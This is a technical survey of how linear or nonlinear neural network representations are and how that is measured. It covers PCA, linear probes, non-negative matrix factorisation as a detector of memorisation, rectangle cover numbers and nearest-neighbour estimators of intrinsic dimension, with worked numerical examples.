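# Measuring how linear or nonlinear neural network representations are

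## What it means for a representation to be linear

Measures of linearity in neural networks describe how much of the structure in a network's internal activity can be captured by straight lines and flat planes. They matter mainly to interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside. "Linear" has several meanings in this literature, and a network can be linear in one sense but not in the others.

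### Background

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number per input, called its activation. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, called the layer's representation of that input. If the layer has q units, the representation is a point in q-dimensional space. Stacking the representations of n inputs gives the activation matrix, which has one row per input and one column per unit. Most measurements in this field start from this matrix.

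The basic operation between one layer and the next is an affine map, Wx + b, which multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a constant vector b. Strictly speaking, a linear map has no added constant, but most of the literature uses "linear" for both. Applying two affine maps in a row is equivalent to applying one, so a network made only of affine maps could compute nothing that a single affine layer couldn't.

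A network therefore needs a nonlinear function between its linear layers. In many networks this is ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For any single input, ReLU switches some units off and leaves the rest unchanged. It is nonlinear only because different inputs switch off different units.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. If the rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), the last is the sum of the other two, so all three lie in one plane and the rank is 2. Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the exact rank of an activation matrix is usually close to the maximum and not very informative on its own.

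Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a graded version of the same idea. The analyst subtracts the mean of each column, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then finds the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. The first k directions hold a share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_q) of the total variance. The linear dimension of the data is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share. The choice of share is a convention. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) mention 80% as a common choice in their review of work on brain recordings, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, and other analysts use 90% or 95%.

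### Shape, readout and map

Readers can easily misunderstand what a claim of linearity refers to. In response to the blog post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, one reader asked what was supposed to be a linear function of what, and whether the claim was about activations, weights, or something else. Another suggested testing it by checking whether f(x + y) is close to f(x) + f(y), where f is the whole network. The post's author replied that the function from input to output is clearly nonlinear and that the claim was about the space of features inside the network, which the proposed test does not address.

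Calling a representation linear can mean at least three different things. The claim may be about shape, meaning that the points the representations form lie on a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, rather than a curved one. It may be about readout, meaning that an affine map can recover a chosen property of the input from the representation. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations while the network stays frozen. Or it may be about the map between two successive layers, meaning that this map is affine on the data in hand.

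A layer containing ReLU can still be exactly linear on some inputs. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) writes the activation matrix of such a layer as A = max(XW, 0), where each row of X is one input to the layer. If every input in the batch activates the same units, one can set the columns of W for the inactive units to zero, remove the ReLU, and get the same A, so the layer is just a matrix multiplication on that batch.

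### Points on a circle

A circle is the simplest case in which the answers differ. Suppose a layer encodes an angle θ, such as a compass heading, and its representation after subtracting the mean is h = cos θ · u + sin θ · v, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one. The layer may have thousands of units, but each unit's activation is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. Assume the headings are spread evenly around the full circle.

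A single angle locates any point on the circle, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. The smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane, so PCA returns two directions, each with half the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic use the same example and call the number of flat dimensions needed the "embedding dimension". They add that a warped ring may need three or more, although a single angle still describes it. They cite recordings from head-direction cells in mice, where the ring had so many twists that its embedding dimension was much larger than one.

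An affine readout can recover the cosine of the angle exactly, since the dot product of u and h equals cos θ, but it cannot recover the angle itself. Every affine readout of h has the form r cos(θ − φ) + c, which rises and falls once per turn and so takes nearly every value in its range twice. For an angle running from −π to π, the best least-squares fit is 2 sin θ, which explains 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance and gives the same output for 45° as for 135°. The representation still contains the angle, because an arctangent recovers it exactly from the sine and the cosine.

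A map between layers can be linear even when the points before and after it lie on a curve. For example, if the next layer rotates the circle by 90°, the map is a matrix multiplication, so it is perfectly linear. If a unit in the next layer instead computes max(cos θ, 0), the best affine fit explains 84% of the unit's variance.

Now keep the network as it is and restrict the data to headings within 30° of zero:

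| Measurement | Full circle | Within 30° of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates needed to locate a point | 1 | 1 |
| PCA directions needed for 95% of the variance | 2 | 1 |
| Variance of cos θ that an affine readout explains | 100% | 100% |
| Variance of θ that an affine readout explains | 61% | over 99.9% |
| Variance of max(cos θ, 0) that an affine map explains | 84% | 100% |

A short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so an analyst who sampled only these headings would call the representation linear by every criterion.

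Trained networks can represent a quantity along a curve inside a linear subspace. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that add whole numbers the way a clock adds hours. They found that the sine and cosine of the relevant angles were linearly decodable, and plotting one against the other produced a circle. In a language model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) locates the running count of characters in a line on a curve inside a six-dimensional subspace.

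In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found curved representations that a linear classifier could still read accurately. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the model's representations traced a curve. A linear classifier identified which of the nine means they had used with an accuracy of 0.87 at the earliest layer and 0.99 at the last. However, sorting points into nine bins is a less demanding test than reading off the mean as a number along one direction, and classifiers trained on one pair of neighbouring means worked only on nearby pairs.

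Whether a circular feature counts against the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space, depends on how the hypothesis is worded. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that his team's earlier definition combined two separate ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circular feature violates the first but can satisfy the second. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects, which hold under different changes of coordinates. These distinctions affect measurement. If the circle is stretched tenfold along one axis, PCA will put 99% of the variance in one direction, although the cosine and sine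 remain exactly as readable as before.

### Why every verdict is relative

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the question of whether the hypothesis is true is not well defined until one says what it is about. Their definition fixes a model M, a location l in it (usually a layer), a distribution D of inputs, and a feature f. The feature comes with a target value y(x) for every input x, a loss function ℓ that scores errors, and a tolerance ε. Writing h(x) for the representation at l, the feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

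E[ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs from D. For a classification task with a loss of 1 per mistake, the left-hand side is simply one minus the accuracy.

With average squared error over the full circle, the cosine passes this test even at ε = 0, but the angle passes only if ε is at least π²/3 − 2, about 1.29 square radians. The definition applies to readout, and also to the map if the target is the next layer's whole output vector. Shape involves no target, but it also depends on the model, the layer and the data.

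How well a linear map fits can depend on both the model and the layer. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted linear maps to what each block (a repeated unit of layers) adds to its input in two language models. In GPT-2, the fit explained about 95% of the variance at every depth reported. In the larger Mistral 7B, it explained 17% at the first block and 93% at the last.

The choice of property can matter even more. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence of a nonlinear code. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Black pieces belong to the current player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, and a single linear rule cannot by itself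 account for that change.

Their example for the dataset uses GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. Vector addition gave the right answer to 75% of analogies of the type "a is to b as c is to what?" on one test, but less than 30% on a larger and more varied one.

### Decodable information and used information

Lee and colleagues also separate the formation of a representation from its use. The inequality above concerns formation, meaning that the property is present and an affine map can extract it. Showing that later computation uses the representation requires intervening on it and observing the corresponding change in the network's output. A successful probe does not show this, because a layer may carry leftovers from earlier processing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes as information that later computation never accesses.

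In the clock-arithmetic networks, Prieto and colleagues kept only the sine and cosine directions and neutralised the rest, which made up over 90% of the dimensions. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed just the sine and cosine directions instead, accuracy fell to 3%.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a very different pattern. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but erasing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points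 for a random link. However, further interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the decodable directions do help to compute where attention goes.

A network can also use information that a probe fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that at some middle-layer positions in image models that count objects, a probe recovered little about the count, yet swapping in activations from another image still changed the model's answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the information.

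### Why researchers measure linearity

One reason to measure linearity is to make networks more efficient, since an engineer can replace a layer with a single matrix if the layer is close to affine on realistic data. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) does this for attention layers, using the least-squares fit from their inputs to their outputs. Salfati replaced the last block of Mistral 7B, which has 218 million parameters, with a linear map that has 6.3 million, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the next block, and the linear map fitted to that block was no longer accurate. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by linearising twelve middle layers one at a time and, after each step,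 briefly retraining the layers not yet replaced.

Another reason to measure linearity is to choose suitable interpretability tools. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for editing a model's behaviour through its activations, says these methods depend on roughly linear structure. Sarfati and colleagues show how such an edit can go wrong when the structure is curved. They tried to shift Llama's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by moving its activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The predicted mean moved as intended, but the spread of the predictions grew far too large because the activations lie on a curve and the straight line leaves it. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to its proper value. Lee and colleagues complain that a large share of the literature cites the linear representation hypothesis to justify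 linear tools without testing it for the layer and feature being studied, so a nonlinear method might have found more.

Linearity can also indicate whether a network has memorised its training data. Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with some or all of the labels replaced at random. A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual examples. On batches of images from a single class, the deep layers were approximately linear in networks that generalised well and strongly nonlinear in networks that memorised. They measured this difference by factorising the activation matrix.

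## Factorising the activations of ReLU layers

A ReLU layer acts as a matrix multiplication on any batch of inputs that all activate the same units. Collins and colleagues based their memorisation detector on this fact. Real batches rarely meet this condition exactly, so they used a measure from the theory of non-negative matrices to quantify how far a batch falls short of it.

### On/off patterns as switches

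The support matrix M of a ReLU layer shows which units each input in a batch activates. It has the same shape as the activation matrix A, and its entry in row i and column j is 1 if input i activates unit j, and 0 if not. When the rows of M are all the same, the layer is linear on the batch.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, studied image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Nearly every training image had its own pattern across all layers, but images of the same class had similar patterns. On MNIST, labelling each image by its nearest neighbours in pattern space was more than 98% accurate for all five convolutional networks they report. Exact matches are more likely in a single layer, which has fewer units than the whole network, but a useful measure still has to handle patterns that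 are similar without being identical.

Collins and colleagues chose the rectangle cover number, rc(M), as their measure. A rectangle is a set of rows and a set of columns, not necessarily adjacent, such that M has a 1 wherever they cross. The cover number is the smallest number of rectangles, which may overlap, needed to contain every 1 in M. One can think of each rectangle as a switch that turns on a fixed group of units. An input may use several switches, and a unit is active if at least one of its switches is on.

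Suppose a layer has four units and four inputs, where the first two inputs activate only units 1 and 2 and the other two activate only units 3 and 4. The rows of M are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Two rectangles cover the ones, one for each block. A single rectangle cannot, because any rectangle containing the top-left and bottom-right entries also contains the top-right entry, which is 0. The cover number is therefore 2, and the layer is linear on each pair of inputs, with a different matrix for each pair.

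If each input activates just one unit, and a different one each time, M is the 4×4 identity matrix. By the corner argument, no two ones on the diagonal can share a rectangle, so the cover number is 4, the maximum for a matrix of this size. Fiorini, Kaibel and colleagues (2011), in *Combinatorial Bounds on Nonnegative Rank and Extended Formulations*, call such a set of ones a fooling set, and its size is a lower bound on the cover number. They also prove that a matrix with h distinct rows has a cover number of at least log₂ h. Fifty images with fifty different patterns therefore need at least six switches, and may need as many as fifty.

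The cover number is an imperfect measure of nonlinearity, even when it is computed exactly. An input that switches every unit off needs no rectangle, so a batch can have a cover number of 1 without being strictly linear. It also doesn't account for how many units each switch controls. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves that two patterns that differ in a single unit correspond to linear maps that differ only by a matrix of rank one. A switch that controls one unit out of 512 changes the layer's map much less than a switch that controls half of them, but each adds one to the cover number.

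### From the cover number to a compression curve

Computing the cover number is hard, and the result is very sensitive to noise, since an activation of 0.0001 counts the same as an activation of 10. Collins and colleagues therefore used the non-negative rank, a related quantity that takes the size of the activations into account. The non-negative rank of A, written rank₊(A), is the smallest k for which A = UV, where U has k columns, V has k rows, and neither contains a negative number.

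A non-negative factorisation provides a rectangle cover. The product UV is a sum of k components, each a column of U multiplied by a row of V. A component is positive exactly where both factors are positive, so its positive entries form a rectangle. Because no component has negative entries, the components cannot cancel each other, so the k rectangles cover every positive entry of A and contain none of its zeros. Therefore, rc(M) ≤ rank₊(A).

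Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *On the Geometric Interpretation of the Nonnegative Rank*, state that the non-negative rank lies between the ordinary rank and the smaller of the matrix's two side lengths. According to *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion* (2026), the two ranks are equal for matrices of rank one or two and can differ from rank three upwards. The smallest matrix for which they differ has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two, so the ordinary rank is 3. But no rectangle can hold more than two of the eight ones, so the cover number is 4, and the non-negative rank is also 4. The arrangement of the zeros raises the non-negative rank above the ordinary rank, and this sensitivity to zeros is the advantage NMF was supposed to have over PCA.

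Finding the exact non-negative rank is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large matrices in general. NMF avoids the problem by fixing k in advance and looking for the non-negative U and V that minimise the sum of squared differences between A and UV.

To measure a layer, the analyst passes a batch through the network up to that layer, collects A, and computes its approximation Ãₖ for a small k. In convolutional networks, each position in each image supplies a row of A. The analyst then replaces A with Ãₖ and runs the rest of the network as usual. The next layer becomes max(Ãₖ W′, 0), where W′ is its weight matrix (the formula omits the constant term for simplicity). The share of correct predictions is the accuracy at that k. Repeating this for larger k gives a curve of accuracy against k.

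The area under the curve summarises it in one number. Suppose one network scores 40%, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100% for k from 1 to 5, and another scores 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 3.5 and 2.0 out of a possible 4. Collins and colleagues interpret a large area as a sign that the layer is nearly linear on the batch. Areas are comparable only if they are computed from the same values of k.

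### What a high non-negative rank can mean

Because rc(M) ≤ rank₊(A), a low non-negative rank means the cover number is also low, so a few switches account for the layer's behaviour on the batch. A high non-negative rank does not determine whether the cover number is low or high.

Consider an activation matrix with 2 in each diagonal position and 1 everywhere else. Every unit is on for every input, so the layer is exactly linear on this batch. The four rows are nevertheless independent, which makes the ordinary rank 4, and the non-negative rank cannot be lower than that. By non-negative rank alone, this layer looks as nonlinear as one with an identity support:

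| Activations of four units on four inputs | Rank | Non-negative rank | Cover number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 2×2 blocks of ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rows 1100, 1010, 0101, 0011 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Identity matrix | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 on the diagonal, 1 elsewhere | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Allowing approximation helps somewhat, because a single component accounts for 89% of the sum of squares in the last matrix but only 25% in the identity, so the two would produce different curves. But if the diagonal entries were 10 instead of 2, the share would fall from 89% to 41%, even though every unit would still be on. NMF needs many components whenever the inputs vary in many directions, whether or not the ReLU has set any activations to zero.

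In other cases the ReLU does raise the rank. Suppose the inputs are only the north, east, south and west headings from the circle example, and the layer has four units, each computing max(cos(θ − φ), 0) for one of these four directions φ. Each heading activates only its own unit, so the activation matrix is the identity, which has rank 4. The matrix of cosines before the ReLU has rank 2. *An Accelerated Alternating Partial Bregman Algorithm for ReLU-based Matrix Decomposition* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general result of this kind, due to Saul, that an identity matrix of any size equals max(0, X) for some X of rank at most 3.

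An analyst could separate the two situations by comparing ranks before and after the ReLU. The rank stays at 4 in the layer with every unit on, but goes from 2 to 4 in the compass layer. When only the activations are available, the factorisation that Wang and colleagues study offers a similar check. It approximates A by max(0, X) with X of low rank, so X can have any negative number where A has a zero. *An extrapolated and provably convergent algorithm for nonlinear matrix decomposition* (2025) points out that if most entries of A are positive, this freedom disappears and the method behaves much like truncated singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. If a layer needs far fewer dimensions under this method than under NMF, the ReLU would matter in that layer. However, Wang and colleagues test their algorithm on clustering and compression, not on network layers.

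Collins and colleagues limit the effect of varied inputs by drawing each batch from a single class. A classifier that has learned general rules should bring images of the same class close together by the deep layers, leaving little variety to inflate the rank. Their comparison suggests that variety has a large effect, since mixed-class batches needed more components than single-class batches under both NMF and PCA, and PCA ignores which entries are zero.

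Restricting the batch to one class reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A memorising network may have spread the images of a class far apart before they reach a layer, which will then have a high non-negative rank even if all its units are on. The high rank would still be a sign of memorisation, but would not show that the layer itself is nonlinear. The paper also does not state whether "class" means the original label or the assigned one in networks trained on random labels. A batch grouped by assigned labels would contain all kinds of image, and its rank would be higher for that reason alone.

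The area under the curve also depends partly on whether the network classifies a typical member of the class correctly. At the left end of the curve, where k = 1, NMF replaces every representation in a fully connected layer with a multiple of one vector. If the later layers have no constant terms, scaling their input by a positive number only scales their output, so the network assigns the same label to every input in the batch. On a single-class batch, this label is either right for every input or wrong for every input. The effect is weaker in convolutional layers, where each image supplies many rows.

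### Experiments on memorisation

For their main experiment, Collins and colleagues trained 60 eleven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They randomised each training label with probability p and trained ten networks at each of six values of p from 0 to 1. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training labels. They then compressed one layer at a time, using ten batches of 50 images, one batch per class.

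Up to the sixth layer, the area under the curve changed similarly in all networks with p below 1, and the authors call this a phase of general feature extraction. From the sixth to the tenth layer, networks trained on more random labels had smaller areas, and the authors locate memorisation in these layers. They describe the eleventh layer as a clustering phase, in which every network groups the images of each class together just before the final classification. Networks trained on entirely random labels went through the same process in earlier layers.

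The result for the eleventh layer is hard to interpret because the published architecture shows no ReLU after it. Its activations could therefore be negative, and the paper does not explain how NMF would handle negative values.

Researchers also disagree about whether memorisation is confined to particular layers. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) cites several studies of image classifiers that place it in the deeper layers, including one in which resetting the final layers to an earlier stage of training reversed memorisation. Maini (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that most layers were redundant for memorised examples, and that the layers that mattered were generally not the last ones. Memorisation often depended on only about five units or channels. Both findings could be compatible with the compression curves, which show where activations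 resist compression, because a few units in an early layer could cause a spread that appears only in later layers.

Collins and colleagues also compared NMF with PCA, which minimises the same squared error but allows negative numbers, and with random ablation, which sets a random selection of columns to zero. They applied each method to the last three convolutional layers together, each with 512 channels. PCA restored good accuracy at small k even in memorising networks, so it distinguished poorly between levels of randomisation. Random ablation distinguished them surprisingly well for a method that ignores the data, but less clearly than NMF. NMF was also sensitive to memorisation in networks trained on clothing images, house numbers and urban sounds.

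Because networks trained on random labels are artificial, the paper also tests 96 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, with different batch sizes, optimisation algorithms and amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The area under the NMF curve had a correlation of −0.82 with generalisation error, and the area for random ablation had a correlation of −0.61. For PCA the paper prints "-.064", apparently a misprint for −0.64, since it ranks PCA second. The squared correlations show that NMF accounts for 67% of the variance in generalisation error, PCA for 41% and random ablation for 37%. NMF therefore improves on PCA, but PCA achieves much of the result without using the zeros. Since all 96 networks were trained on the same dataset, the experiment can't show whether the areas are comparable between tasks.

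The same measurement can indicate when to stop training. Collins and colleagues trained networks for 10,000 batches of 100 images, about 20 passes through the data, and recorded the test error every 250 batches. The error began to rise after roughly the fifth pass. In the three runs they show, the lowest test error coincided almost exactly with the first peak in the NMF area. However, they smoothed the curves over a radius of two passes, which is coarse for locating an event around the fifth pass.

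Their last test used VGG-19, an existing network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compressed its three deepest convolutional layers on batches of 50 training images from each of 50 classes. At small k, accuracy on single-class batches was higher than without compression, which they attribute to the removal of noise. The increase could also occur because compression makes the images in a batch more alike, which helps if the network recognises the typical image. Mixed batches regained their normal accuracy only at large k. Across classes, the area under the curve correlated with test accuracy at 0.78, so the method could identify the classes on which the network generalised poorly.

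The reverse experiment removed the part of the activations that NMF or PCA had captured and passed on only the remainder. This harmed networks trained on correct labels more than memorising networks, even though networks trained on correct labels were more robust to random ablation. Networks that generalise well thus seem to rely on a few shared directions, and losing random units matters little as long as those directions survive.

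### Does memorisation make layers less linear?

These experiments are good evidence that memorising networks have less compressible activations, but weaker evidence that the ReLUs are the cause. If memorisation worked mainly through more complicated switching, we would expect networks that memorise to have many more on/off patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) tested this in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, using networks with three layers of 32 units, trained on MNIST with varying shares of random labels. They drew straight lines through input space and counted the regions of constant pattern that each line crossed. Their theory predicted about 96, one per unit. Networks that memorised more had slightly more regions, but the number always stayed within a small constant factor of its value before training.

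Hanin and Rolnick used small networks and counted regions along a line, which differs from comparing the patterns of real images in one deep layer. A few extra boundaries could matter a great deal if they ran between images of the same class. Still, the result makes it less likely that a large increase in switching explains the NMF curves.

Measurements of rank fit the alternative explanation, that memorisation increases the number of directions a network uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks trained on true and random labels using effective rank, a graded count of directions that gives little weight to weak ones. The effective rank of the inner layers was low with true labels and much higher with random labels. Effective rank has no non-negativity constraint, so this difference does not depend on where the zeros are.

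The timing of the measurement may matter too. Bathula (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, tracked the effective rank of the last layer's gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. When some labels were wrong, this rank rose while the network was memorising them and fell once it had fitted them. A gradient-based detector that looked only at the finished network could therefore miss the rise. This result concerns gradients rather than activations, however, and the NMF experiments did find differences in fully trained networks.

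A network with a poor compression curve may still retain the structure of the true classes. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained image classifiers on partly shuffled labels. They then used PCA to fit a flat subspace to each class's activations at a given layer, keeping 99% of the variance. To classify a new image, they chose the class whose subspace made the smallest angle with the image's representation. They defined the classes by the same corrupted labels used to train the network, so the method did not use the correct ones.

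A fully connected network trained on MNIST with about 72% of the training labels changed classified only 34% of test images correctly. Using the subspaces in its later layers to classify the images gave over 80% accuracy. A convolutional network trained on clothing images was 25% accurate, while its best layer gave about 75%. When Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted the subspaces using the true labels instead, one layer of an MNIST network trained on fully shuffled labels reached 95%, although the network's predictions were no better than chance. The effect was much smaller on harder data. In a network trained on a fully shuffled dataset with 100 classes, the same procedure reached 4%, where guessing would give 1%.

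In the easier cases, a linear method could still recover the true classes from a network that had memorised false ones. The NMF curve measures how many components the network needs to reproduce its own predictions. That number can be high even when a few flat subspaces can separate the true classes.

### Later uses and the problem of negative activations

Most later work that applies NMF to activations examines the components one by one as possible concepts instead of counting them. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, 2025) describes an approach in which the analyst cuts images into patches, collects the network's non-negative activations for them, and factorises the resulting matrix. The rows of V serve as a dictionary of concepts, and the entries of U measure how strongly each concept is present in each patch. Varying the entries of U shows how much each concept affects the output.

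*FACE* (2025), a paper on concept extraction, points out that NMF minimises the error in the activations, not in the predictions, so a close approximation of the activations can still change what the network predicts. It proposes a version of NMF that also keeps the predictions close to the originals. The same weakness affects the compression curves, because Collins and colleagues use these changes in prediction as their measurement. A fall in accuracy may only mean that the classifier relies on a direction with little variance, which NMF discarded because it contributed little to the squared error. Even a perfectly linear layer could show such a fall.

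NMF also has no guarantee of finding the best factorisation, whereas PCA is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time (*Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, 2025). NMF algorithms usually improve U and V step by step from a starting guess. Because the problem is non-convex in U and V together, they can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. For this reason, *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) compared nine existing NMF frameworks by running each from nine kinds of starting point. A bad start makes a layer look less compressible than it is. Repeating each factorisation from different starting points and keeping the one with the smallest error reduces this risk.

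More fundamentally, the method needs activations that are never negative. Many language models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output is slightly negative for some inputs, or gated units, which multiply two signals together and can output positive or negative numbers. Shifting or splitting the activations could make them non-negative, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may distort their structure.

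The usual substitute is semi-NMF, which allows negative values in the features V but not in the coefficients U. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the fully connected layers in language models, where each feature is a weighted group of units and each input is a sum of features. Semi-NMF keeps much of what makes NMF easy to interpret because it can add features but not subtract them.

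Semi-NMF, however, loses the link to linearity. Its features can be negative, so one component can cancel another, and the components no longer provide a rectangle cover. The number of components it needs is also at most one more than the ordinary rank. Adding a large enough constant to all the coefficients of an unconstrained factorisation makes them non-negative, and one extra component, with the same coefficient for every input, removes the excess. The number of components therefore shows how many linear dimensions the activations occupy, but gives almost no information about the nonlinearity of the layer that produced them.

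## Linear and intrinsic dimension of activations

The number of components that semi-NMF needs is a count of flat directions, so it cannot distinguish a flat surface from a curved one that bends through the same space. It is more informative when compared with the intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinates that locate a point on the surface where the data lie. For the circle of compass headings, the number of components was 2 and the intrinsic dimension was 1. In trained networks the gap is often much larger, and researchers have taken it as evidence that representations are curved.

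### Two ways to count flat directions

One count is the linear dimension already introduced, the number of PCA directions that hold a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. The other is the participation ratio of the PCA eigenvalues λᵢ,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

which needs no cutoff. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly m. It falls as the eigenvalues become more unequal.

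Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 10 and the first three add up to 9, so three components hold 90% of the variance. The squares add up to 41.5, so the participation ratio is 100/41.5, or about 2.4.

The two counts can differ much more when there are many small eigenvalues. With one eigenvalue of 50 and a hundred of 0.5, it takes 81 components to hold 90% of the variance, but the participation ratio is only about 4. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) reports participation ratios for language models that are lower than its estimates of intrinsic dimension. A flat space that contains a surface must have at least as many dimensions as the surface, but the directions counted by the participation ratio held only 60–80% of the variance, so they did not contain the data. Similarly, a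 flat cloud with the 101 variances in the example has an intrinsic dimension of 101, despite its participation ratio of about 4. The paper's main results use the number of components that hold 99% of the variance instead.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

Most studies of neural networks estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. A small enough piece of a curved surface is nearly flat, so this works even if the whole surface is twisted.

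The most common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco et al. (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest. This ratio tends to be smaller in higher dimensions because most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the second.

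To make this precise, suppose the points lie on a d-dimensional surface, and their density is constant around a given point as far as its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so a smaller ball of radius r₂/t holds a share t⁻ᵈ of the larger one. The ratio μ exceeds t exactly when the nearest neighbour falls inside the smaller ball. Therefore,

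P(μ > t) = t⁻ᵈ for t ≥ 1.

This Pareto distribution does not depend on the density of the points, so crowded and sparse regions can contribute to the same estimate. Facco and colleagues derive the same law from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.

The corresponding probability density is d · μ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾. If the N ratios are independent, their log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Its derivative with respect to d is N/d − Σ ln μᵢ, which is zero at

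d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

For example, if four points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.1, the natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.182, 0.405, 0.693 and 0.095. These add up to 1.376, so the estimate is 4/1.376, or about 2.9.

Four points are far too few for a reliable estimate. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) replaces N with N − 1 to remove a bias, which lowers the estimate here to 2.2. The paper's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 6.4. With 2,000 points, the interval would extend only about 4% either side of the estimate, if the assumptions hold.

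Facco and colleagues originally fitted a line instead of maximising the likelihood. For each ratio μ, they computed F, the share of ratios no larger than μ, and plotted −ln(1 − F) against ln μ. Under the Pareto law, the points should fall on a line through the origin with slope d. A few very large ratios can tilt this line, so they discarded the largest 10%. This changed the estimate from 6 to 22 in a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme values. On a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the estimate was 2.01 with or without those ratios.

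### Using more distant neighbours

An older method, the k-neighbour maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel, uses more of each neighbourhood. If r_j is the distance from a point x to its j-th neighbour, the estimate at x is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. For neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the two logarithms are 0.693 and 0.288. Their mean is 0.490, so the local estimate is about 2.0.

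MacKay and Ghahramani proposed combining the local estimates into one number for the whole dataset by averaging their inverses and then inverting the result. Local estimates of 2 and 10 would give 3.3, while a plain average would give 6. With k = 2, the rule reduces to the TwoNN formula. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it with k = 20 to the internal states of a model answering mathematics questions. A larger k makes the estimate less noisy but requires the density to be roughly constant, and the surface nearly flat, over a larger region.

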